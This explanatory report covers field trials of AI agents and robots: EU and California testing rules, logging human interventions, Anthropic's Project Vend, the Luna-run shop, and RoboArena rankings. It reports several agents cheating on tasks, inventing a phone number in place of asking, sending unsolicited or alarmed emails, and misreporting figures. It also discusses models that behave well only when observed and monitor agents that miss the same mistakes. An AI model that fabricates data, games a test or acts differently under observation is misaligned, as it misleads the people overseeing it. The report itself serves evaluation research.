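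The Act provides two routes for such a test. Under Article 57, a company can join a regulatory sandbox, in which a national authority agrees a plan with the company, supervises the work and gives legal guidance. If the company follows the plan and guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it, but the company remains liable for any damage it causes. The European Commission invited comments until January 2026 on draft common rules for these sandboxes (*Regulatory Sandboxes*).

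Under Article 60, a company that develops a high-risk system can test it outside a sandbox, alone or with an organisation that may later use it. The main conditions are these:

- The company submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has to approve it.
- It registers the test in an EU database, with some exceptions.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, which the company can extend once by another six.
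- Participants give informed consent under Article 61, after the company has explained the purpose, the duration and any likely inconvenience. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data.
- The company gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and a written agreement divides responsibility between the company and any partner.
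- People can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, waives the consent requirement for law enforcement when asking for consent would prevent the test. It also treats consent to the test as separate from consent to the use of personal data, so one signature may not cover both.

Under a German government bill of February 2026, a test counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, according to *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a summary by the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband. This protects companies from delays, but an overworked authority could approve a dangerous plan without reading it.

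These conditions also limit what researchers can learn. Article 61 generally rules out natural field experiments on high-risk systems before launch, because participants have to know about the test. The time limit would also exclude some useful studies. The Thai accuracy study of Google's eye-screening program enrolled patients for about 15 months, and a company planning a similar study in Europe would probably need a sandbox, where the authority can allow a longer test. The consent rules cover people who participate in the test, and it is unclear whether a passer-by in view of a robot's camera counts as a participant.

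### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before the testing rules took effect.

| | Original Act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sandbox in each country, or shared with others | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that companies can test under Article 60 | Those in Annex III | Also products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys |
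| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft | No testing route outside sandboxes | Countries may allow tests under a new Article 60a |
| Plans for a real-world test in a sandbox | Unclear whether a company needed one or two | The sandbox plan includes the testing plan |
| Main requirements for high-risk systems | From August 2026 (Annex III) and August 2027 (Annex I) | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |

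The amendment did not change the six-month limit, the consent rules or the right to withdraw. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the maker of a robot that counts as high-risk machinery can use Article 60a only in a country that has chosen to allow such tests and has adopted a framework for them. Each framework must require an agreed testing plan, informed consent and qualified oversight, but it need not include Article 60's requirements for registration in the EU database and for outputs that people can reverse. The second omission is understandable because a collision can't be reversed, but it means that safety depends more on the stopping rule and the safety operator.

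Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, but the main requirements for finished high-risk products do not apply yet. A company that tests a recruitment program under Article 60 today needs a plan, approval and consent, while a company that launches one without testing can wait until December 2027 to meet the main requirements. A program launched before then is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although programs for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until these later dates, the Act gives companies little reason to test before launching. Data protection and discrimination law apply to both testing and launching.

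### Permits for cars and ethical review for medicine

California regulates automated vehicles through permits for successive stages of testing. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026) announced revised rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Reuters (Mishra, 2026).

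Manufacturers must also submit a "structured safety case" for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations, according to Fredly (2026) in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. An older version of *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.04* requires proof that the manufacturer can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. The new rules do not change the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, according to Inside Global Tech.

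The mileage rule requires a manufacturer to gain experience under supervision before it removes the driver. Meeting the rule does not prove that the car is safe, because 50,000 miles is far too short to measure the rate of fatal crashes, and testers learn less from miles on quiet roads than from miles in a city centre.

Before a medical trial begins, an independent ethics committee checks that the researchers have kept the risks as low as they can and that the expected benefits justify them. Each patient then normally gives consent and can leave at any time. In larger or riskier trials, a monitoring committee reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. A medical AI trial in Europe may need ethical approval as well as approval under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which does not replace any ethical review that other laws require.

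In California, the state accepts the risk on behalf of every pedestrian, and no pedestrian can withdraw. This difference is partly practical, because a car company can't collect signatures from everyone in San Francisco. But medical researchers can't always ask for consent either, and US rules allow some emergency research on unconscious patients, for example after a cardiac arrest. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients must stand to benefit. The researchers also have to consult the local community and announce the study beforehand. Most pedestrians near a test car would not meet the requirement to benefit, but a car company could easily consult the community and announce its tests beforehand.

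### The dispute over testing on the public

Supporters of public testing point out that laboratories miss faults that appear in use. If a company launches a product without a field test, those faults reach many more people, with no supervisor there to step in. Suppose a trial of a delivery robot in two districts would cause 0.05 injuries on average, and has a 20% chance of finding a fault that would injure ten people after a national launch. The trial would then prevent two injuries on average, 40 times as many as it causes. Supporters add that delay can also do harm. If automated cars will eventually crash less often than human drivers, each month without them leaves people exposed to the higher risk from human driving.

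The argument about delay is the weaker of the two, because it holds only if the car is safer, which the trial is meant to test. The calculation also depends on what would happen without the trial. If further testing on a closed course had a 15% chance of finding the same fault, the public trial would add only five percentage points to that chance and prevent 0.5 injuries. That is still ten times the harm the trial causes, but the closed test should come first. If a regulator could forbid the launch, the comparison with an untested national launch would no longer apply.

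Opponents mainly object that the people in the two test districts face all of the danger during the trial, while the benefits go to the company and to future customers elsewhere. Some residents may never use the robot. A doctor may not enrol a patient in a risky trial without consent, even if the results would save many others, and opponents see no reason why a company should have more freedom to test a robot on a pavement.

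Societies accept many small risks without asking everyone exposed to them, because daily life would be unworkable if every stranger had a veto. Learner drivers, for example, don't need pedestrians' permission to use the road, but they are subject to rules on licences, supervision and insurance. Supporters of field tests can reasonably argue for the same approach, but the comparison is imperfect. Most people have been learners or will want their children to learn, so they share both the risk and the benefit. When a company tests in one district and sells in another, residents of the test district bear the risk without sharing the benefit.

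The total number of injuries prevented is therefore not enough to justify a test. Testing among bystanders is easiest to defend when the added risk to each person is small compared with the risks already present there, closed tests have stopped finding new faults, and someone outside the company can end the trial. The company should also pay injured bystanders without requiring proof that it was at fault, since they bore a risk for its product. Consulting residents beforehand would give them some influence over where and when the machine runs, though it would not amount to consent from each of them. A few conversations with subway passengers and pharmacy customers might have persuaded the researchers on the New York traffic island to choose another site.

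## Running the trial and recording human help

People help almost every AI system during a field trial. They restart software, free stuck wheels, answer questions and sometimes undo the system's mistakes. Unless the team records this help, nobody can tell afterwards how much of the work the system did.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at ten open-world evaluations, which give an agent one long, realistic task. In one of them, two AI agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents cheated when they worked alone, but one of them succeeded with human guidance. A report that left out the guidance would have turned a failure into a success. Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations, which also suit most other field trials:

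1. State which ability the trial measures and what a success would prove.
2. Let people clear obstacles unrelated to that ability, but record when, why and how they did it.
3. Analyse the logs closely and publish them.
4. Monitor the system while it runs.
5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report the cost together with the result.

### Dry runs and rules for helping

A dry run is a rehearsal whose results do not count. It should use the final equipment and include every step that the team can rehearse without affecting outsiders. For example, a restaurant robot could deliver empty plates after closing time while observers fill in the real forms, which tests the forms as well as the robot. If observers disagree about whether moving a chair out of the robot's way counts as help, the team can still rewrite the definition before the trial.

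The team also needs written rules for when a person may step in. The rules for the restaurant robot might look like this:

| Situation | What the helper does | How the delivery counts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could get hurt | Stops the robot at once | Failed, and the stopping rule applies |
| The building loses power | Restarts the delivery later | Left out of the success rate, but reported |
| The robot asks for help | Gives only the help on a prepared list | Assisted |
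| The robot has not moved for two minutes | Frees it | Assisted |
| The robot is slow or takes an odd route | Nothing | As usual |

Waiters will find it hard to leave a slow robot alone, especially with a hungry guest watching. They need to know that if they rescue it early, nobody will learn whether it would have freed itself.

The number of interventions can be misleading even when every one is recorded. Suppose people step in 12 times while a robot makes 100 deliveries. If each intervention happened in a different delivery, the robot completed 88 deliveries without help. If six deliveries needed two interventions each, it completed 94 without help. The team should therefore report the number of interventions, the number of deliveries that needed any, and the minutes people spent intervening.

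### Logs, monitoring and costs

A complete log records what the system received, what it did and when, which version was running and how much it cost. It should also include what people said and did. Software can store an agent's actions automatically, but somebody has to write down what it doesn't capture, such as a waiter nudging a robot with her foot.

Reading the logs after a trial is too late to prevent harm. In AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A person can't follow every step, because the log of a long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Kapoor and colleagues suggest adding a second agent that watches the first and flags anything unusual. The alerts should go to someone who can stop the trial. If the second agent corrects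 the first directly, it becomes part of the system under test, and the team should describe it that way.

Cost records should include human labour and separate the cost of preparing the trial from the cost of each attempt, since someone who repeats the task pays for the preparation only once.

### An iPhone app in ten days

Kapoor and colleagues applied these practices when they had an agent publish an app in Apple's App Store. They asked for a simple app because they were less interested in programming than in the paperwork: security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy, questionnaires and Apple's review. The agent combined Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer service. They defined success as the app appearing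 in the store. They also counted human interventions and separated the unavoidable ones from those caused by the agent's limitations.

Preparation took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The researchers fixed several faults they found in two dry runs. They stopped both runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, so they could not measure how much the wait for a decision would cost.

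In the main trial, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. Model fees came to roughly $1,000, of which development and submission cost $25 and checking for Apple's reply cost about $975. The total alone would therefore overstate the cost of building an app this way. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, and without prompting, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

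The approved app's sound switch does nothing, and its store screenshots contain obvious formatting errors. Publication was a good measure of whether the agent could get through Apple's process, but a poor measure of the app's quality.

When the researchers reviewed the logs, they also found a problem that nobody had noticed from the result. Apple's form had asked for a phone number, and the agent had made one up, using a number reserved for fiction. It could have asked the researchers, as it did about missing login details in the same trial.

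### Five interventions or one

People stepped in five times. Three interventions resulted from Apple's rules, which require a person to approve the release and prevent software from clicking through sensitive security dialogs. Another was a restart after OpenClaw crashed. The fifth came when the agent could not find login details it had already received. A researcher suggested reusing them, but the agent found and used a stored access key instead.

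Kapoor and colleagues attribute only the fifth intervention to the agent. They acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgement call. Other readers could reasonably classify the crash differently.

| What the reader wants to know | What counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model need help that it could have avoided? | Missing login details | 1 |
| Would the model and OpenClaw run unattended if Apple allowed it? | Missing login details and the crash | 2 |
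| How often did a person have to act? | All interventions | 5 |
| How often did a person act, or should the agent have asked one to? | All interventions and the invented phone number | 6 |

The headline figure of one intervention is fair to Claude Opus 4.6, but a company using the whole package also has to deal with the crashes, just as a farmer who bought Vegebot would have to deal with its weak arm. The invented phone number shows a weakness in counting interventions. An agent that invents an answer needs fewer interventions than one that asks, so the team should also count the times the agent should have asked and didn't.

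The best protection against a flattering count is to write an entry for every intervention as it happens:

- the time and the step the system had reached
- whether the system asked for help or a person decided to give it
- the person's exact words or actions
- whether the person supplied information, made a decision or did physical work
- what would probably have happened without the help
- the category (outside rule, infrastructure, system limitation, safety or tester's mistake) and the reason for choosing it

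Two people who did not build the system should then classify the entries separately and publish their disagreements. The report should give the total as well as the count for each category, so that readers who disagree with the classification can do their own sum. (Companies that test automated cars face similar choices when they count the times a driver took over.)

### Project Vend

Human help is harder to separate from ordinary work when an agent runs a shop than when it publishes an app, because running a shop has no clear end point. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance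 fall below zero. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

The shop lost money, nearly 20% of its value according to *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*, a summary by the news aggregator Ground News. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave employees a 25% discount, although they made up almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

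Andon Labs had already simulated the task in a benchmark called Vending-Bench, but the office exposed the agent, Claudius, to customers who enjoyed misleading it. The office trial also produced a failure that nobody had thought to test for. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after describing the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

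### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful shop, which grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The agent ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. A second agent designed T-shirts and other merchandise. A third, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets.

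Anthropic thinks that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. The chief executive agent seems to have helped less. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. An agent used to monitor another agent built on the same model may therefore miss the same mistakes.

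The new failures were stranger than selling at a loss. The two agents were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote to name the chief executive agent, one employee convinced Claudius that a whole department had voted the same way, and Claudius ended up announcing a human employee as the new chief executive. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested the agent in their newsroom and talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

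Comparing the phases cannot show which change made the shop profitable, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and kept adjusting them throughout. The employees who shopped there had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. By this report's definitions, Project Vend was a productive example of in-situ prototyping. To find out whether the chief executive helped, Anthropic could have switched it on and off in randomly chosen weeks and kept everything else the same.

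The team also needs records that don't come from the agents. In one message, Seymour Cash reported a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. The error is small, but it is a good reason to calculate profit from bank and supplier records. The team should also state whether profit includes model fees and the hours of human helpers. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, including help getting out of awkward situations with customers.

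### The shop that dismissed a worker

In 2026, Andon Labs moved the experiment to a shopping street in San Francisco, where it leased a shop, Andon Market, for three years. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reported that the shop lost $13,000 within weeks of opening in April and closed for three days because Luna had not scheduled anyone to work.

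The shop's balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months, according to Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* ("An AI agent has fired a person for the first time"). Some of the money bought shelves and stock that the shop still owns, so not all of the drop is a loss. But the shop had not made a profit by August. In September, a reporter found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, with revenue far below the cost of running the model, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

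The most famous event in the trial shows why the record of human help matters. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported that Luna, which runs on Claude, had dismissed an employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Kommersant's summary of the *Time* report and Profile.ru describe how it happened:

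1. Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it, so the lateness continued.
2. A person at Andon Labs told Luna to find the policy and check the employee's attendance.
3. Luna recommended a formal warning.
4. The person replied that staff had already held several formal talks with the employee, and asked Luna to consider whether the job suited him or her.
5. Luna recommended dismissal.
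6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

People intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, and the intervention at step 4 came just before Luna's recommendation changed from a warning to dismissal. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson conceded that the step 4 intervention was a leading question. "An AI recommended dismissal after a manager hinted at it" would be a more accurate headline than "An AI fired a worker". Andon Labs was right to step in, since somebody's job was at stake. It also employs all the workers itself so that nobody's livelihood depends only on the agent. But the interventions make the episode poor evidence of how Luna would manage staff alone. Without them, Luna would probably have left the lateness unaddressed for longer.

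Other help may never be logged. According to Slashdot, a shop assistant told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because following them would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove a loose coaster that is actually a built-in electrical cover. Each time he ignores the request, he corrects the system's mistake but leaves no record. Willison (2026) relays that staff at a Stockholm café run by another Andon Labs agent had to explain that they could not cook the 120 eggs it had ordered because the café has no stove. A short daily form on which staff list the instructions they ignored or corrected would capture much of this work.

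Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers. When someone online asked for logs that separated human decisions from the agent's, Luna replied in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. That may be true, but the system under test is the wrong source for that claim. Approving an order for greeting cards and dismissing someone each count as one decision, so even an accurate percentage would reveal little about who controls the important ones.

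### Is a single run an anecdote?

The App Store trial meets this report's conditions for a field experiment, though it consisted of only one attempt. The researchers set the criterion for success beforehand, recorded everything and released the full logs. This weakens the objection that one app and one shop are only anecdotes, which is sound when someone picks an interesting event afterwards and leaves out the rest.

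One success shows that a task can be done under the conditions of the trial. This trial showed that an agent could get through the paperwork, which someone at Apple could have doubted until then, and Kapoor and colleagues told Apple four weeks before they published. The trial covered only a simple app, and the reviewer raised no substantive objections, so the result does not show whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

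A single success says very little about how often the agent would succeed, and selective publication makes this worse. If ten teams each tried an agent with a 10% success rate once and only successful teams published, the chance of at least one published success would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Readers would see one success and never hear of the nine or so failures. Teams can prevent this by announcing a trial before it starts and publishing the result, whatever it is.

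One invented phone number proves that the agent can invent data, but not that it usually does. Reviewers can miss faults in a very long log, so finding none does not prove that the agent behaved well. Long trials contain many repeated decisions, such as the hundreds of requests that Seymour Cash approved. These give a better idea of how often something happens than a single event does. But they all came from one setup and largely the same customers, so they are weaker evidence of how the agent would behave elsewhere than decisions from many setups.

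Repeating part of a trial can be much cheaper than repeating all of it. Building and submitting the app cost $25, so for about $500 the researchers could have repeated that part 20 times, using a copy of Apple's form, and counted how often the agent invented a phone number. They would still need one full run on the real App Store to see how Apple's reviewers respond.

### Telling the agent about the test

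An AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. An unusually tidy task or an obviously invented company name may reveal the test. The model may then act more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, or focus on what it expects the testers to score. This resembles the awareness gap in List's equation, except that the subject is the system itself.

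Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation because they thought a capable model might work it out anyway. They also publish their evaluations openly, so future models may come across them. Andon Market supports their concern, since Luna's comments about its decisions were a reply to an online discussion of the experiment. Telling the agent also let the researchers explain which help it could request freely, such as solving a CAPTCHA. Otherwise it might have avoided asking and got stuck unnecessarily.

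They also argue that awareness of being tested matters less when a trial measures ability. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test. Awareness is a bigger problem when testing whether a model behaves honestly or safely, because the model may behave well only when observed.

The argument holds for the successful publication, but not for everything else the trial measured. The researchers told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. They acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number instead of asking for one. The warning may also have reduced the number of interventions, so the reported count of one is less certain than the publication itself. The argument also doesn't cover failures, because a model that recognises a test might perform below its ability.

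Deceiving the agent can also cause problems. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic told the agent, Claudius, that it was using email when it was using Slack, and Claudius discovered the discrepancy. Anthropic does not know whether this contributed to the blazer episode.

For a trial of ability, it makes sense to tell the agent that it is being tested and to publish the exact wording. A team that wants to measure conduct should instead run the task many times, disclose the test in a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare the logs. A difference would show that disclosure changes behaviour. If there is no difference, the agent may have recognised the test in both halves, so the team should also compare these logs with logs of ordinary use, from users who have agreed to this.

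## Comparing robot systems across many places

To find out which of two robot policies is better, a team has to test both under the same conditions. This is manageable in one room but not across many buildings, because nobody can reproduce the lighting, camera angles, furniture and clutter of a Berkeley office in Montreal. Even two robots of the same model differ slightly.

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands and finds that 98 state what counts as a success, but no two use the same criterion. In one paper, the hand has to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while in another, half a second in simulation is enough. Only 70 of the papers state how many trials a success rate is based on.

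### Running both policies in the same scene

A better solution is to test policies in pairs. An evaluator sets up a scene, runs one policy, puts everything back and runs the other. Scenes can differ across the study as long as both policies in a pair face the same one, because a condition such as a dim kitchen then makes the task harder for both.

A coin toss should decide which policy goes first, because the first run can change the conditions for the second, for example by creasing a towel. The evaluator also shouldn't know which policy is running. Someone who hopes the new version wins may put the objects back in a slightly easier position for it, or score a half-closed drawer more generously.

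Pairing also saves trials. Suppose a team runs policies A and B once each in 100 scenes:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45 scenes | 15 scenes |
| A fails | 5 scenes | 35 scenes |

A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. If the team had tested each policy in its own 100 scenes, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 7.0 points

and the approximate 95% interval would run from −4 to 24 points, so B might be the better policy. In the paired test, the standard error depends on the 20 scenes where only one policy succeeded:

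√(15 + 5 − (15 − 5)²/100) / 100 = 4.4 points

The interval now runs from 1 to 19 points, which favours A. With separate scenes, the team would need about 258 trials per policy for the same precision. Sharing scenes reduces the number of trials this much only because the two policies tend to fail in the same scenes.

### How RoboArena works

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, used paired tests to compare policies at seven universities. Every university had the same type of robot, a single Franka arm with a two-finger gripper and several cameras, mounted on a mobile table. The policies ran on remote servers, so a company could submit one without handing over the model. Each comparison has five steps:

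1. An evaluator asks a central server for a comparison, and the server picks two policies at random.
2. The evaluator chooses a place, arranges the objects and writes an instruction. The task can be anything the robot can safely try.
3. The evaluator runs the two policies one after the other, knowing them only as A and B, and matches the starting conditions closely.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one was better and explains why in writing.
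5. The evaluator's computer sends the answers and recordings to the server, which adds them to the ranking.

Evaluators' preferences can reflect differences that the scores don't measure. In one comparison, both policies took an object out of a bowl and earned full marks, but the evaluator preferred the one that put it down next to the bowl. In 11% of comparisons, the scores were equal or favoured the policy that the evaluator did not prefer. Since evaluators decide for themselves what makes a policy better, they may reward speed or smooth movement. Progress scores are more useful to a buyer who only needs the dishes to end up in the sink.

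Evaluators earn one credit for each comparison they run and can use it for a comparison that includes their own policy. This gives laboratories a reason to test other people's policies. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator tries it in a few scenes and stops it if it might damage the robot.

The blinding is imperfect because evaluators see the internet addresses of the policy servers. Teams usually host their own policies, so a team could recognise its own address. Routing all traffic through the central server would fix this. The trials are also not field experiments in the strict sense, because the evaluators arranged the scenes, but the same procedure would work in customers' homes.

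### From preferences to a ranking

RoboArena has to turn hundreds of separate preferences into one ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Suppose A wins 30 of 40 comparisons with B (odds of 3 to 1), and B wins 24 of 36 with C (odds of 2 to 1). If C's ability is set at 0, B's is ln 2 = 0.69 and A's is ln 2 + ln 3 = 1.79. The model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, although the two were never compared directly. If they had been, a computer would find the abilities that best fit all the results together.

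The model treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the task:

P(A beats B) = Σ ν_t × S(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) × [1 − S(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t)]

Here S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and the sum runs over groups of tasks. For each group t, ν_t is its share of the comparisons, τ_t is its difficulty, and ψ shows how much better or worse a policy does on it than its general ability suggests. Each term is the chance that A succeeds and B fails. With θ_A = 1, θ_B = 0 and no ψ, the difficulty has this effect:

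| Task | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy (τ = −4) | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Medium (τ = 0.5) | 38.7% | 14.3% |
| Very hard (τ = 5) | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A is ahead by about 2.7 to 1 in every row, but very easy and very hard tasks seldom produce a winner. The ψ terms can reverse the order. If A has a ψ of −2 on cloth tasks, B wins them by about 2.7 to 1.

The groups do not necessarily correspond to real types of task, because the program infers them only from wins, losses and ties, with no information about the tasks. With its default of 60 groups, it estimates more than 500 numbers for seven policies. The results for the 21 possible pairs of policies provide only 42 independent numbers (the share of wins and of ties for each pair), so the data cannot determine all the estimates. The extra terms are worth using only if they improve the ranking.

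### Results from 612 scenes

Atreya and colleagues ran 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they had evaluators run the other five policies in every scene too, for a total of 4,284 trials. The average progress scores from these trials gave a reference ranking. They also compared RoboArena with a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy, or 308 trials.

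RoboArena's ranking correlated significantly better with the reference ranking than the fixed test's did, and the version with task terms came closest to the reference. About 100 comparisons, or 200 trials, were enough for a good ranking. This fits the earlier calculation for homes, where testing in new places added more information than repeating attempts in the same place.

The setup favoured RoboArena, however, because its comparisons took place in the same scenes as the reference trials and supplied two sevenths of them, while the fixed test used other tasks. The result shows that the 17 fixed tasks are a poor guide to how policies perform on tasks evaluators choose themselves. The fixed test may still rank the policies correctly on its own tasks.

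### How certain the order is

The Bradley-Terry model ranks every policy, even if neighbours in the ranking differ only by luck, and RoboArena's published ranking has no confidence intervals. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 5,106 RoboArena trials with a method that limits the chance of any wrong ordering to 10%.

| Policy | Average progress | Place that the data support |
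|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 45.9% | 1 to 5 |
| PG-FAST | 43.0% | 1 to 5 |
| PG-FAST-Spec | 42.8% | 1 to 5 |
| PG-FSQ | 41.9% | 1 to 5 |
| PG-Diff | 40.3% | 1 to 5 |
| π0 | 35.0% | 6 |
| PG-Bin | 5.1% | 7 |

The Bradley-Terry rankings changed as the data grew. The version of the model with task terms ranked PG-FSQ first after 2,450 trials and π0-FAST first after 5,106. A team choosing among the top five could reasonably decide by speed or price rather than rank.

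Badithela and colleagues also call some Bradley-Terry rankings incorrect, such as one that put PG-Diff above π0-FAST. That goes too far, because they judge the rankings by average progress, while the Bradley-Terry model uses evaluators' preferences, and evaluators may prefer a policy that makes slightly less progress. But it is still a problem if the top-ranked policy changes with more data, whichever measure is right.

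### The leaderboard in June 2026

RoboArena now has a public leaderboard. In early June 2026, Spirit v1.6, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, led with 1,924 points, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Nvidia's policies Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and DreamZero followed with 1,881 and 1,763. Jungco (2026), in *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking*, cautioned that the result does not settle who leads in robotics.

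These are Elo scores, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 43 points means that evaluators would prefer Spirit's policy to Nvidia's best in

1 / (1 + 10^(−43/400)) = 56%

of comparisons. Distinguishing this from an even match would take about 500 direct comparisons, at 5% significance and 80% power.

Later that month, one of RoboArena's creators reported evidence of manipulation and said the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark (Pertsch, 2026, in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). Some teams had often failed to complete the comparisons assigned to them, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons, including Spirit's. Having few comparisons makes a policy's rank uncertain, but it is not evidence of cheating.

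Teams can distort a ranking by abandoning comparisons they are losing. Suppose a policy would win 50 of 100 comparisons against an equal rival, but its team abandons 30 of the 50 it would lose. Its recorded win rate is then 50 out of 70, or 71%, which corresponds to about 159 extra Elo points. The maintainers should therefore log every comparison when the server assigns it, and teams should not evaluate their own policies.

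### Which tasks, which robot and which cause

Atreya and colleagues let evaluators choose the tasks partly so that the test can become harder as policies improve. The ranking then depends on what robotics researchers like to try. Suppose two policies have these success rates:

| | Pick and place | Tool use | Average if 80% of tasks are pick and place | Average if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
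| Policy B | 55% | 45% | 53% | 50% |

Changing the mix of tasks in a benchmark can change which robot policy ranks first, even if the policies stay the same. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a case from RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average. It struggled with precise movements but did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Another model might have led if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

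Buyers can deal with this by weighting the results according to their own tasks. RoboArena's records allow this because a vision-language model sorts the tasks into categories. The model agreed with a human expert in about 95% of 448 cases. In the original comparisons, π0-FAST usually beat or tied its rivals at picking up and placing objects, but did worse than them with tools and drawers.

Buyers can also learn little about humanoid or two-armed robots from tests on a fixed arm with a two-finger gripper. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes another system for testing robots, raises this objection and adds that RoboArena is poorly suited to testing one factor at a time. If a policy fails to pick up a glass in a dim office, the cause could be the glass, the light or the camera angle. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend smaller, targeted tests alongside RoboArena.

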